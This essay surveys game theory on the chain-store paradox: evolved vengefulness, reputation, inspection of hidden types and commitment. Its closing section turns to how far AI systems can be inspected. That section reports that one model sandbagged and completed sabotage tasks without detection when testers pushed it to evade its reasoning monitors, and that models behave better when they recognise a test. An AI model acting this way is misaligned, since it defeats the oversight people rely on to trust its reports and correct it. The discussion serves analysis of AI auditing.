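| 10% to 90% | Enter only if the incumbent looks soft | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Above 90% | Stay out of every market | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the middle range, vindictive incumbents earn much more than rational ones, so their share grows until it reaches 90 per cent. Above that level, accidental entries slowly reduce it, so the population settles at about 90 per cent vindictive. If one entrant in a hundred comes in by accident, both types earn about 1.47 at that share, and a fight occurs in about one market in a hundred.

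When fewer than 10 per cent of incumbents are vindictive, they are so rare that an entrant who meets a tough-looking one assumes the impression is wrong. Entrants come in, the vindictive incumbents lose their fights, and their share falls to zero.

The vindictive type earns more in the middle range only if entrants' impressions are right more than 62.5 per cent of the time. When impressions are less accurate, too many entrants mistakenly challenge vindictive incumbents and leave rational ones alone.

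Heifetz and colleagues also gave an example in which players see one another's preferences with noise, and the population still does not end up maximising material payoffs. They could not extend this to games in general, because games with hidden information often have many equilibria close together, and whether a preference raises a player's material payoff can depend on which equilibrium is played.

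### Vengeance among strangers

In *Equilibrium vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2009) allowed people to be vengeful to any degree. In their game, the first player can walk away, which gives each player 0, or trust the second player. The second player can then cooperate, which gives each player 1, or cheat, which gives the second player 2 and the first player −1. After being cheated, the first player can take revenge, losing *c* for each unit of harm done to the second player.

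Friedman and Singh use a number *v* for how strongly a person craves revenge. They chose a formula for the satisfaction of revenge under which an avenger gives up exactly *v* of their own payoff to reduce the cheater's by *v*/*c*. Cheating then yields 2 − *v*/*c*, which is less than the 1 from cooperating if *v* is greater than *c*.

Suppose *c* is 0.5. Someone with a *v* of 0.6 would spend 0.6 to do harm of 1.2, leaving the cheat with 0.8. A second player who knows this cooperates. Someone with a *v* of 0.4 would do harm of only 0.8, and the cheat would keep 1.2, so the second player cheats.

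A little vengefulness is therefore worse than none, because it doesn't prevent cheating and still harms the avenger whenever an accident gives them a grievance. Friedman and Singh (2003), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, call this the *threshold problem*. Evolution can maintain a strong taste for revenge, reducing it to the minimum that deters cheats, but it pushes a weak taste back towards zero, so it is hard to explain how the strong taste arose. The 10 per cent minimum in the chain-store table is a similar obstacle, but it concerns how many people are vindictive rather than how strongly they feel.

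The other difficulty is that anyone who could look vengeful without being so would get the respect and avoid the losses from taking revenge. Friedman and Singh compare this to the Viceroy butterfly's mimicry of the Monarch. Monarchs feed on toxic milkweed, taste foul, and have bright markings that warn off birds. Where Monarchs are common, Viceroys have evolved nearly identical markings, and by their account they get the protection without the unpleasant diet.

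When the imitators, the Viceroys, become too common, a hungry bird does well to try each butterfly and spit out the bad ones. Both kinds can persist if Monarchs survive being spat out. Friedman and Singh also describe outcomes in which the Monarchs evolve to stay ahead of the Viceroys or the Viceroys become unpalatable themselves. They consider the field evidence inconclusive.

In Friedman and Singh's 2009 model, people sometimes act by accident and sometimes misjudge one another. They found only two long-run outcomes: either the vengeful type dies out and the players gain nothing from each other, or vengeful and unvengeful people both survive and gain from cooperation. The single chain-store meeting with imperfect impressions has the same two outcomes.

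This result answers two challenges that Larry Samuelson raised against the whole approach in 2001: whether a taste can survive when people may have any degree of it, and whether it can survive when others can't see it perfectly. But the result assumes a fixed rate of misjudgement, and imitators have a strong incentive to raise that rate. In their earlier paper, Friedman and Singh looked for a remedy in small groups with strong social norms, where neighbours who have known someone for years are harder to fool than strangers. Members of these groups also have to deal with outsiders.

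### What vindictiveness costs over 20 markets

A vindictive incumbent survives much more easily in the repeated game, even though nobody can see its type. Its material payoff follows from the strategies in Kreps and Wilson.

With a prior of 0.1, nobody enters the first 17 markets, so both types earn 25.5 there. In markets 3 and 2, a rational incumbent is indifferent between fighting and accommodating, so it would lose nothing on average by always fighting, as the vindictive type does. The two types' expected payoffs therefore differ only because of market 1, the last, where a rational incumbent would accommodate an entrant and a vindictive one fights and loses 1. The vindictive type's expected shortfall equals the probability that entrant 1 enters after the incumbent has fought every earlier entrant.

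After the fight in market 3, entrant 2 stays out with probability 2/3, and entrant 1 then certainly enters. If entrant 2 enters instead, entrant 1 follows with probability 1/3. The chance of entry in the last market is

2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 7/9,

or about 0.78. The vindictive incumbent earns 24.7 against the rational one's 25.5.

That is a difference of 3 per cent, and the percentage falls as the row of markets gets longer. With 200 markets the shortfall is still 7/9, but a rational incumbent earns 295.5, so the difference is about a quarter of 1 per cent.

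The share of vindictive incumbents still falls. Suppose each incumbent leaves successors of its own type in proportion to its earnings, and that entrants always know the current share. Starting from 10 per cent, the share reaches 6.25 per cent after about 17 generations, at which point entry begins one market earlier. The shortfall then changes:

| Share of vindictive incumbents | Markets open to entry | Rational incumbent earns | Vindictive incumbent's shortfall |
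|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 1 | 28.5 | 1 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2 | 27 | 0.33 |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 3 | 25.5 | 0.78 |
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 4 | 24 | 0.48 |
| 1/64 to 1/32 | 5 | 22.5 | 0.68 |

The shortfall goes up and down because it depends only on entrant 1, who is certain to enter when there is one market but is usually deterred by a fight against entrant 2 when there are two. As the number of markets grows, the shortfall settles near 0.6. It never reaches zero, so if nothing else intervenes, vindictive incumbents keep getting rarer, and rational incumbents gradually lose the income that depended on the vindictive ones.

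### What could hold the share up

The decline would stop, and the share would stay at 10 per cent, if just three or so in every thousand successors of rational incumbents turned out vindictive, perhaps because a firm passed to a hot-tempered heir. Mailath and Samuelson used the same kind of turnover to sustain a single firm's reputation.

Having to calculate may also reduce the rational incumbent's payoff, since it must work out when to start sometimes giving in and with what probability, while the vindictive incumbent always fights. If this reduced the rational incumbent's payoff by 0.8 over the 20 markets, slightly more than the vindictive incumbent's 0.78 shortfall, vindictive incumbents would do better than rational ones when their share was below one quarter and worse when it was between one quarter and one half. A small share would therefore grow to one quarter and stay there.

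Thinking probably doesn't reduce a rational incumbent's payoff by that much. The incumbent could follow the crude rule "fight until the last market, then give way" and would earn the full 25.5 in this equilibrium. Many of Tingley and Walter's subjects came close to that rule without much effort.

The crude rule also threatens the vindictive type more directly. Friedman and Singh point out that many earlier models of vengeance unravel because slightly less vengeful people always do a little better. Suppose incumbents that fight everywhere except in market 1 replaced the truly vindictive. Entrant 1 could then enter safely, so market 2 would become the last one worth defending. An incumbent that also gave way there would do better still. Selten's induction would then happen over generations, without anyone having to reason it through.

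A taste for fighting is less likely than a plan to give way in the last town, because someone who enjoys punishing intruders will enjoy it there too. To remove fighting there, evolution would have to produce a taste with exceptions. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* gives a reason why it might not. In that model, complicated strategies are costly. If players face only one game, the costs favour a simple fixed action over maximising a utility that includes other people's payoffs. Maximising such a utility becomes stable again if players face many different games and each special rule is costly enough. On this account, vindictiveness could survive in the chain-store game because the same preference is useful in other games.

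### Reciprocity in repeated games

Joel Guttman's *On the evolutionary stability of preferences for reciprocity* models a population of *opportunists*, who maximise their material payoffs, and *reciprocators*, who would rather cooperate with an opponent than exploit one. Both types act optimally given their own preferences, and their shares of the population change from one generation to the next.

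Guttman (2003), in *Repeated interaction and the evolution of preferences for reciprocity*, had reciprocators and opportunists meet at random to play a prisoners' dilemma with a known number of rounds. The model has a single evolutionary equilibrium, in which reciprocators cooperate throughout their careers and opportunists cooperate until the last stage, then cheat.

Much like the rational incumbent, the opportunists imitate the other type until doing so brings no later benefit. But both types can persist only if they earn the same material payoff, so reciprocators have to make up elsewhere for what they lose at the end. In the chain-store game, nothing makes up for the vindictive incumbent's loss of 7/9 unless there is turnover, a cost of thinking or some benefit outside the game. Guttman shows that a repeated game can itself sustain unusual types, but his result concerns a taste for cooperation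 and doesn't carry over to a taste for fighting.

### Reputation without forethought

In the models discussed so far, entrants know the share of each type and work out what it implies. *Reputation by imitation* (Vignolo, 2003) drops this assumption from an evolutionary chain-store game. Its players need only follow rules under which the strategy that currently earns the most never becomes less common. Each entrant can also choose which local market to enter.

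This choice makes a large difference to incumbents that fight. Suppose half of the incumbents always fight and half always accommodate, and there is one entrant for every two markets. If entrants pick markets at random, a fighter faces entry half the time and averages 0.25, while an accommodator averages 0.75, so imitation would spread accommodation. If entrants can pick their targets, they all go to the accommodators. A fighter then earns 1.5 and an accommodator 0, so imitation spreads fighting.

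Vignolo found that under some conditions the equilibrium with reputation effects emerges in the long run. He presented this as support for Selten's view that reputation depends on limited rationality. But the mechanism differs from that in the 1982 models, because entrants avoid a fighter without having to wonder whether it enjoys fighting.

In Vignolo (2010), *Imitation and Selective Matching in Reputational Games*, the freedom to choose an opponent favours reputation in ultimatum games but not in trust games. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. A player who refuses gives up money, as an incumbent does by fighting an entrant, so the chain-store game looks closer to the ultimatum game. Mailath and Samuelson's firm, which needs customers, is closer to the trust game.

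### The two routes side by side

Heifetz and colleagues treat the 1982 reputation models and the evolution of preferences as related because in both, a player gains when others expect it to pursue something other than its material payoff. In the evolutionary account the player actually pursues something else, whereas in the reputation models most players only need others to think they might.

| | Reputation | Evolved vindictiveness |
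|---|---|---|
| Can entrants see the type? | No | Yes, at least roughly |
| How many meetings are needed? | A long series | One |
| Vindictive share needed | About one in a million with 20 markets | More than 10% if impressions are right 90% of the time |
| Fights per 100 markets | About 3, all near the end | About 1, mostly after accidental entries |
| Who bears the cost of fighting? | Everyone who fights, but the vindictive more heavily | The vindictive |

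The figures come from the running example and would change with other payoffs, but most of the differences have clear causes. A hidden type can't influence anyone in a single meeting, so the entrant must be able to recognise it. In a long series, even a rational incumbent has a reason to fight, so repetition deters entry as visibility does in a single meeting.

Repetition also explains why so few vindictive incumbents are enough. Rational incumbents supply most of the deterrence in the series, while in the single meeting it all has to come from vindictive ones.

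Fights are rare under both evolved vindictiveness and reputation, for different reasons. Evolved vindictiveness leads to fights when entrants misjudge an incumbent or enter by accident, which can happen at any time. Reputation leads to fights only in the last few markets. If the prior probability that an incumbent is vindictive is 0.1, vindictive incumbents do about 39 per cent of the fighting.

The two accounts differ most in who bears the losses from vindictiveness and who benefits. A visibly vindictive incumbent bears the losses and collects the benefits itself. In the reputation equilibrium, nine rational incumbents each earn 25.5 because a tenth, vindictive incumbent is willing to fight to the very end, and that incumbent earns 24.7. If the vindictive type disappeared and entrants realised it, the other nine would earn nothing. None of them has any reason to take its place, because each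 would lose 0.78 by doing so and the benefit would go mostly to the rest.

Like the Monarch, a vindictive incumbent would do better without its imitators. If every incumbent that looked vindictive really was, the vindictive incumbent would have no entrants to fight and would earn the full 30.

Reputation could still depend on evolved preferences. People may have acquired a taste for revenge in small communities where neighbours knew one another's tempers, and then carried it into markets where competitors can't see it. Entrants would then have a reason to suspect that an incumbent is vindictive, and selection within the market would be slow to remove that reason. Some of the 8 per cent of fights in Tingley and Walter's single-entrant game may have been mistakes. But if they all reflected a taste for fighting, a prior of 0.08 would be enough to deter entry in the first 17 of the 20 markets.

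## What inspection of types does to a reputation

In the chain-store game, a rational incumbent profits from the entrants' doubt about its type and could lose those profits if someone discovers its type. *Inspection* is any way of learning a player's type other than by watching its past moves. An entrant might study the incumbent's accounts, question its former managers or read their contracts. How much inspection hurts the incumbent depends mainly on who sees the result and what mistakes the inspector can make.

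This example keeps *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0.5 and 20 markets from the running example but lowers the prior to 0.01. That is above the threshold for entrant 7 (about 0.008) and below the one for entrant 6 (about 0.016), so the first 14 entrants stay out. A rational incumbent expects to earn 14 × 1.5 = 21. A vindictive incumbent expects to earn less in money, about 20.5, because it also fights in the last market.

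### When everyone sees the result

Suppose an inspector determines the incumbent's type without error before market 20 and publishes it. Dilmé and Kolb prove that play then continues as if the type had always been common knowledge. A rational incumbent plays Selten's game and earns nothing, while a vindictive one faces no entry and earns the full 30.

A vindictive incumbent would therefore welcome the inspector, while a rational one would pay up to 21 to keep him away. The entrants gain too, because each can now enter safely whenever the incumbent is rational. This is worth 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5, to each entrant, and most of them previously got nothing.

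An inspection that everyone expects affects play before it happens. Suppose one is due between markets 11 and 10. A rational incumbent will earn nothing after the inspection whatever it does, so it has no reason to fight to protect the later markets. The first ten markets therefore work like a separate ten-market game, with the last six open to entry, and the incumbent expects to earn only 4 × 1.5 = 6 from them. If the inspection had been a surprise, the incumbent would have earned 15 by then.

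An inspector who might turn up at any time has the same effect on a rational incumbent as impatience. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a visit between any two markets, the incumbent should give each later market 90 per cent of the weight of the one before. Its expected payoff is then about 11.6 instead of 21. Kreps and Wilson found that reputation stops working in this example when the discount factor is below 0.4. So if the chance of a visit between markets is above 60 per cent, a rational incumbent gives way to the first entrant.

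### When only one entrant looks

Suppose entrant 20 secretly learns that the incumbent is rational, and nobody suspects that it knows. If entrant 20 enters, the incumbent still has a reputation to protect with the 19 remaining entrants. Accommodating would cost the incumbent 13 × 1.5 = 19.5 in later markets, while fighting costs 1, so it would fight. Entrant 20 knows this and stays out, even though it knows the incumbent isn't vindictive.

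The same knowledge, gained secretly, would be worth nothing to any of the first 14 entrants, because they mostly fear a rational incumbent protecting its reputation. Entrant 7 comes closest to finding it useful. Without looking, it puts the chance of a fight at 64 per cent. If it learns that the incumbent is rational, the figure falls to 63.6 per cent, still well above the 50 per cent at which entry would break even.

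All the entrants could inspect the incumbent's type and still stay out, as long as each thought the others had not inspected it, much as in Milgrom and Roberts's example with three situations.

This holds only if the inspection is secret. If the later entrants know that entrant 20 has inspected the incumbent's type, they can learn from whether it enters. Entrant 20 could only lose by entering against a vindictive incumbent, so entry suggests that it found a rational one. If the later entrants draw this conclusion, the rational incumbent has no reputation left to protect and accommodates, so entrant 20 can enter safely.

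In another equilibrium, the later entrants dismiss the entry as a mistake and the incumbent fights as before. But that belief is hard to defend, for much the same reason that Kreps and Wilson rejected beliefs under which fighting signals weakness. An entrant that can prove what it saw can more simply publish the proof and then enter.

### Tests that make mistakes

Most inspections can be wrong. A public test before market 20 might, for example, identify every vindictive incumbent but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of rational ones as vindictive.

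Out of 1,000 incumbents, 10 are vindictive and 990 are rational. The test flags all 10 of the vindictive and 99 of the rational, so a flagged incumbent has a reputation of 10/109, or about 0.092. That is enough to keep out the first 17 entrants, and a rational incumbent lucky enough to get this result expects 25.5. The 891 unflagged incumbents are all rational and everyone knows it, so they earn nothing. Before the test, a rational incumbent therefore expects

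0.1 × 25.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.55.

Now let the test also miss 10 per cent of vindictive incumbents. It flags 9 of them along with the 99 rational ones, which gives flagged incumbents a reputation of 9/108, or about 0.083. The first 17 entrants still stay out. The unflagged group consists of 891 rational incumbents and 1 vindictive one, so its members have a reputation of 1/892, or about 0.0011. This is just above the threshold for entrant 10, so 11 entrants stay out and an unflagged rational incumbent expects 16.5. Before the test, a rational incumbent expects

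0.1 × 25.5 + 0.9 × 16.5 = 17.4.

One missed incumbent in a thousand makes all the difference between 2.55 and 17.4, because all 891 unflagged rational incumbents can imitate it.

| Public test | Reputation if flagged as vindictive | Reputation if not flagged | Rational incumbent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.01 | 21 |
| Makes no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags 10% of rational types by mistake | 0.092 | 0 | 2.55 |
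| Misses 10% of vindictive types | 1 | 0.0010 | 16.5 |
| Makes both mistakes | 0.083 | 0.0011 | 17.4 |

The two kinds of mistake have very different effects. A test that never flags a rational incumbent by mistake lowers a bluffing incumbent's income only from 21 to 16.5. A conclusive negative, a result that no vindictive incumbent could have received, ruins a rational incumbent because it brings its reputation to 0, and no later fight can restore it. A result that only makes the vindictive type much less likely opens a few more markets, since the number of exposed markets grows only with the logarithm of the prior.

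An inspector who wants to stop incumbents from bluffing should therefore focus on not missing vindictive ones. With the false-flag rate held at 10 per cent, cutting the miss rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent lowers a rational incumbent's expected income from 17.4 to 12, and cutting it to 0.1 per cent lowers that income to about 8. The test works about as well as a conclusive one only when it misses fewer than about one vindictive incumbent in 12,000.

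The contrast is sharper in longer rows of markets. With 200 markets and no test, a rational incumbent expects a payoff of 291. The test that makes both mistakes reduces this by about 1 per cent, to 287.4, while the test that never misses a vindictive type reduces it to 29.55.

### News that keeps arriving

Repeated unreliable tests of an incumbent's type can badly damage its reputation, even though a single test does little harm. In Dilmé and Kolb's game with outside news, the report after each market is inconclusive, but on average it lowers a rational incumbent's reputation. Adding markets makes a reputation more valuable, but it also adds reports that can destroy it.

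Dilmé and Kolb found that the outcome depends on the cost of a fight. In the running example, when an entrant is close to staying out and the incumbent's reputation is very low, a fight roughly doubles that reputation, and news then pushes it back down. In a long enough row, every early entrant stays out, however small the prior, only if a fight deters enough entrants to recover its cost before the news undoes its effect. If a fight costs 1 and each deterred entrant is worth 1.5, the fight has to deter at least two-thirds of an entrant on average.

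To see roughly what this requires, suppose that the incumbent takes a test after every market, that each test is right nine times in ten, and that the errors are independent. Dilmé and Kolb assume a continuous range of signals, so their theorem does not strictly cover a test with two results. A single failure divides the odds that the incumbent is vindictive by nine, which more than cancels the doubling from a fight. A rational incumbent takes 1/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1.25 tests on average before its failures outnumber its passes, so a fight deters only 0.25 entrants on average. That is worth 0.375, much less than the incumbent loses by fighting.

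By this calculation, a tiny reputation can deter anyone only if each test is wrong at least one time in five. Dilmé and Kolb show that even if the incumbent cares about the future as much as the present, full deterrence survives only up to a finite cost, because the news limits how long the incumbent can benefit from a fight.

The rational incumbent usually earns less when news about its type is more accurate, and its income falls to what it would earn in a single market as the news becomes fully revealing. But less accurate news can also hurt an incumbent that is impatient enough, because it can make the next report more likely to eliminate the gain from a fight.

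Wiseman (2009), in *Reputation and exogenous private learning*, showed that a patient rational incumbent facing an endless sequence of entrants is still guaranteed a positive payoff if the signals are noisy enough, even when it can't see them. Hu (2013), in *Reputation in the Presence of Noisy Exogenous Learning*, extended the result to other games and found a better guarantee. Fudenberg and Levine's older argument, that fights can raise a reputation only a limited number of times, fails here because the signals keep lowering the reputation between fights. Entrants may therefore keep coming back forever even though the incumbent fights every one.

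Hu's guarantee for a very patient incumbent in the running example is

1.5 − 2.5λ / ln 2

per market, where λ is the relative entropy of the news, a measure of how quickly it tells a rational incumbent from a vindictive one. If each report is right 60 per cent of the time, the incumbent can count on at least 1.21 out of 1.5, whereas Wiseman's formula gives 0.04. At 70 per cent, Hu's guarantee is 0.28, and at 75 per cent it is no longer useful. The size of the prior drops out, because it affects only how much the incumbent has to spend on fights at the beginning.

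Hu has to assume that a vindictive incumbent could produce any report that a rational one could produce. Without that assumption, λ can be infinite and there is no guarantee, just as a single conclusive negative result ruins the incumbent in the one-off test.

### What entrants make of silence

Incumbents' types may become known even without inspection. A vindictive incumbent earns 30 if everyone knows its type and about 20.5 if they don't, so it would want to prove its type. Suppose that every vindictive incumbent can do so at no cost and a rational one cannot fake the proof. Then all the vindictive incumbents offer proof, entrants conclude that any incumbent that stays silent is rational, and the rational incumbent ends up with 0.

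This argument is as fragile as the conclusive negative. If one vindictive incumbent in ten cannot prove its type, a silent incumbent has a reputation of about 0.001. Eleven entrants still stay out, and a rational incumbent earns 16.5. If half of the vindictive incumbents lack proof, a rational incumbent earns 19.5. A bluffing firm is therefore fairly safe as long as there are innocent reasons for silence, such as protecting trade secrets that the proof would reveal.

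Mere declarations don't count as proof, since a rational incumbent would announce whatever a vindictive one announces.

### Choosing to be vindictive

So far, chance has decided the incumbent's type. An incumbent that could visibly make itself vindictive would not need a reputation. It would earn 1.5 from each market, or 30 from 20 markets, without ever having to fight. Visibly vindictive incumbents also earn 1.5 from a single market in the evolutionary models.

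Thomas Schelling set out two conditions for this kind of commitment in 1960, as Huck and Müller (1998) explain in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. The commitment has to be irreversible and the rival has to learn of it reliably, and both conditions are hard to meet.

The owner of the chain store could delegate the decision to a manager who wants to fight, by temperament or because of how the owner pays him. *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) mentions contracts that give managers strong incentives to fight entry. If entrants see the contract and believe it, they stay away and the owner never has to pay for a fight.

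Suppose the contract pays the manager 0.2 for each fight and nothing otherwise. If an entrant arrives in the last market, fighting would lose the owner 1.2, including the bonus. The owner and manager are both better off if the owner pays the manager 0.3 to accommodate instead, so they abandon the contract. An entrant who foresees this enters. Fighting in the previous market therefore can't deter entry in the last one, and Selten's induction extends the argument to every earlier market. Adolph and Wolfstetter note that incentive contracts are typically open to this kind of renegotiation.

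Hiring someone who loves fighting has the same weakness if the owner can dismiss him or pay him to stop once an entrant has arrived, so delegation deters entry only if the owner has given up that control.

### Commitments that rivals see imperfectly

Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that a nearly reliable signal can be worth nothing, so the second condition may be harder to meet than it looks. If the follower is certain which commitment the leader has made, it will treat any contrary signal as an error and ignore it. The leader can then switch to something more profitable without any reaction, so the follower can't be right to be certain of the original commitment.

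Adolph and Wolfstetter applied this argument to the chain store. In their version, a small proportion of incumbents can commit at the start to a plan covering every market, and entrants observe that plan with slight noise. The other incumbents decide as they go.

An incumbent bound to fight everywhere would lose about 0.5 on average by fighting in the last market, when it has nobody left to deter, so it would do better to leave that fight out of its plan. Entrants who expected the original plan would take any sign of the change for a copying error. But entrants can also work out that a sensible incumbent would make this change, so the incumbent can't deter entry in the last market, and the market before it becomes the last one worth defending. The same reasoning then removes the fight there and in each earlier market in turn. Adolph and Wolfstetter conclude that everyone enters and nobody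 fights.

Their result undermines one of Milgrom and Roberts's reasons for the entrants' doubts, that the incumbent might have committed itself in advance. It doesn't affect doubts about the incumbent's tastes, costs or understanding of the game, because the incumbent didn't choose those and can't change them to avoid the cost of the last fight.

Adolph and Wolfstetter also excluded randomised plans, which matters a great deal. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with some randomisation in which commitment keeps nearly all its value when the noise is small.

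The game in Huck and Müller's experiment shows how this works. A leader and a follower each choose a large or a small output:

| Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | 4.80 | 2.40 |
| Large | Large | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Small | Small | 6.40 | 3.20 |
| Small | Large | 3.20 | 4.80 |

The follower does best by choosing the opposite of the leader's output, small if the leader's is large and large if it is small. With perfect observation, the leader chooses the large output, the follower responds with the small one, and the leader gets 4.80. If the follower ignored the signal, the leader would always do better with the small output, so the only equilibrium without randomising gives the leader 3.20, however rare errors in the signal are.

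In the other equilibrium, with a 1 per cent error rate, the leader chooses the small output one time in a hundred. This leaves the follower slightly unsure what the leader has done, which gives it a reason to pay attention to the signal. A signal of "small" is equally likely to be true or an error. After that signal, the follower is indifferent and chooses its own small output 49 per cent of the time, as if the leader's were large. This keeps the leader indifferent too, with an expected payoff of about 4.78.

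Huck and Müller had 20 pairs of subjects play five rounds at each noise level, with new partners every round. At 1 per cent noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose the large output in the first round and 19 in the last. At 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Inexperienced players facing a lot of noise behaved somewhat as Bagwell predicted, but with practice they moved towards the equilibrium that preserves the commitment. Each player had only two options, so the result may not carry over to long plans like those of Adolph and Wolfstetter.

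Since then, theorists have found commitment more robust in some settings and less robust in others. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game survives when a little noise is added, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games a small cost of observing the first mover's action destroys the value of commitment, just as noise can, though that value returns if players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that if the second mover in a contest can pay for a more precise signal, there is an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value.

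Both outcomes are possible in the chain store. In an example with a single market, the incumbent chooses its type and the entrant can pay 0.01 to see it. If every incumbent stays rational, no entrant pays to look, so an incumbent that made itself vindictive would not deter entry and would only end up in a fight.

But there is also an equilibrium in which 98 per cent of incumbents are vindictive. An entrant then just breaks even by inspecting, because it finds a rational incumbent 2 per cent of the time and gains 0.5 by entering. If one entrant in a hundred enters by accident, being vindictive slightly lowers an incumbent's payoff, and inspection by only about one entrant in 150 makes up for the loss. Very little inspection can therefore sustain a lot of deterrence, provided that most incumbents have already chosen to be vindictive.

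### Programs that read each other

A computer program could in principle meet both of Schelling's conditions, since it does what its code specifies and others can read the code. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this case in *Program equilibrium* (2004), where each player submits a program that reads the other's program before it acts.

In a single round of the prisoners' dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. Any change to one program would make the other cheat, so neither player wants to change theirs, and they cooperate without repetition or reputation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for one-shot games played by programs that can read each other.

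In the chain-store game, making both sides' programs transparent brings back the problem of too many equilibria. If the incumbent's program always fights, an entrant's program that reads it will stay out. But if the entrant's program always enters, the incumbent does best to submit one that accommodates.

Tennenholtz's players know each other's payoffs. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton added private information in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023). A player may want to prove something about itself but hold back because the other player could exploit the information. For example, an incumbent might have to open its records to prove that it will fight, when those records also show which of its branches are weakest.

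DiGiovanni and Clifton let players commit to disclosing information only if the other side makes a suitable commitment in return. The incumbent's program could release the records only to a program bound not to use them against the incumbent. They prove a folk theorem and give conditions under which the players reach an outcome that they could not all improve on even if they had known everything from the start. The theorem requires that players can verify one another's commitments, which is much easier with a short program than with a large AI system.

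### When both sides bind themselves

If both sides can commit, they may make incompatible commitments. Suppose two bargainers are dividing a sum of money. Each decides, before seeing what the other has done, whether to bind itself to demanding 60 per cent. If only one binds itself, the other accepts 40 per cent. If neither does, they split the money equally, and if both do, they get nothing.

In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each binds itself with probability 0.2, so they clash 4 per cent of the time and each expects 48 per cent of the money. If the available demand is 80 per cent instead, each binds itself with probability 0.6, so they clash 36 per cent of the time and each expects only 32 per cent. Unlike the firms in a war of attrition, they can't give in once they see that the other side is serious.

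If one bargainer can inspect the other's commitment before making its own, it will settle for the smaller share, which prevents the clash. But each side would therefore rather commit first and have the other inspect, so the ability to inspect can start a race to commit.

Programs that read each other could avoid this by splitting the money equally with any program that would do the same. But to discourage greedier opponents, they have to refuse a program that demands 60 per cent, even if both sides then get nothing. Two such programs with different standards for a fair share would still refuse each other and get nothing, even though each could read in advance what the other would do.

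## How far AI systems can be inspected, and how they behave in such games

Tennenholtz's players can read each other because each is a short program. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text, consists of billions of numbers, its *weights*. Nobody can look at those numbers and tell whether the model would fight an entrant at a loss. People who want to know have five main ways to find out:

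| Kind of inspection | Who can use it | Who sees the result | How conclusive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules of conduct | Anyone | Everyone | Weak, since they state only what the developer wants |
| Weights or code | The developer, or anyone if they are public | Whoever holds them | Strong for a short program, weak for a large model |
| Internal representations | Whoever holds the weights | Usually the developer first | Suggestive |
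| Written reasoning | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer | Useful, but less so for some newer models |
| Behavioural tests | Anyone who can use the model | Whoever the tester tells | Good for ordinary conduct, weak if the model recognises the test |

### What each kind of inspection can show

Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* recommends that companies make the character of their AI systems as easy to verify as possible. They could publish the rules they train a model to follow and the standing instructions they give it, and train it to answer honestly when people ask about its motives. Published rules reach every entrant at once, which hurts a bluffing incumbent most. But the rules alone are weak evidence, because a developer that wanted its system to look vindictive could publish rules that call for retaliation even if the system didn't follow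 them.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can look for patterns in its internal activity. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues described one set of these patterns, the J-space, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic, which develops Claude, gives an example in its summary of the work. Once the pattern for "France" is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. Most of what a model does happens outside the J-space, so a habit of retaliating might not show up in it.

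Outsiders can use the method too if the weights are public. The article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Entrants facing a closed model have to rely on what its developer chooses to tell them.

Anthropic has also isolated patterns that correspond to character traits. According to ZME Science, Anthropic's researchers could make a model suggest unethical acts and express contempt by switching on an "evil" pattern. A developer with such a tool can read a model's type and also change it. No published experiment seems to have used internal readings to distinguish a model that prefers to fight from one that is bluffing.

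Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can check this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that these checks work less well than they did for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

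These results come largely from tests in which Astra was told to hide. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in Astra's reasoning, and found Astra less likely overall than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. It still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading what a model writes. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring "fragile". Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried more about the precedent, because other companies might extend Astra's architecture until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

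More people can run behavioural tests than any other kind of inspection. But in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models sometimes recognise a test and behave better when they do. A vindictive system might therefore look harmless to its developer. As the false-negative calculations showed, a few missed vindictive types are enough to sustain a rational incumbent's bluff.

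The developer of a closed model knows far more than its rivals about how the model would behave, much as Kreps and Wilson assumed. A developer that profits from its model's reputation for toughness also has little reason to publish a test showing that the model would give way.

### Many copies with one disposition

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If the copies share a disposition, what one does is evidence about all the others. Human incumbents have nothing quite like this, although a chain store's branches come close when one manager decides for all of them.

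Suppose ten copies of an AI system each defend a row of 20 markets, one row after another, with the payoffs of the running example and a prior of 0.1. If entrants judge each copy separately, ten rational copies expect to earn 10 × 25.5 = 255. If everyone knows that the copies share a type, and each copy aims for the highest combined total, the ten rows work like a single row of 200 markets. Only the last three markets are then open to entry, and the copies expect to earn 295.5.

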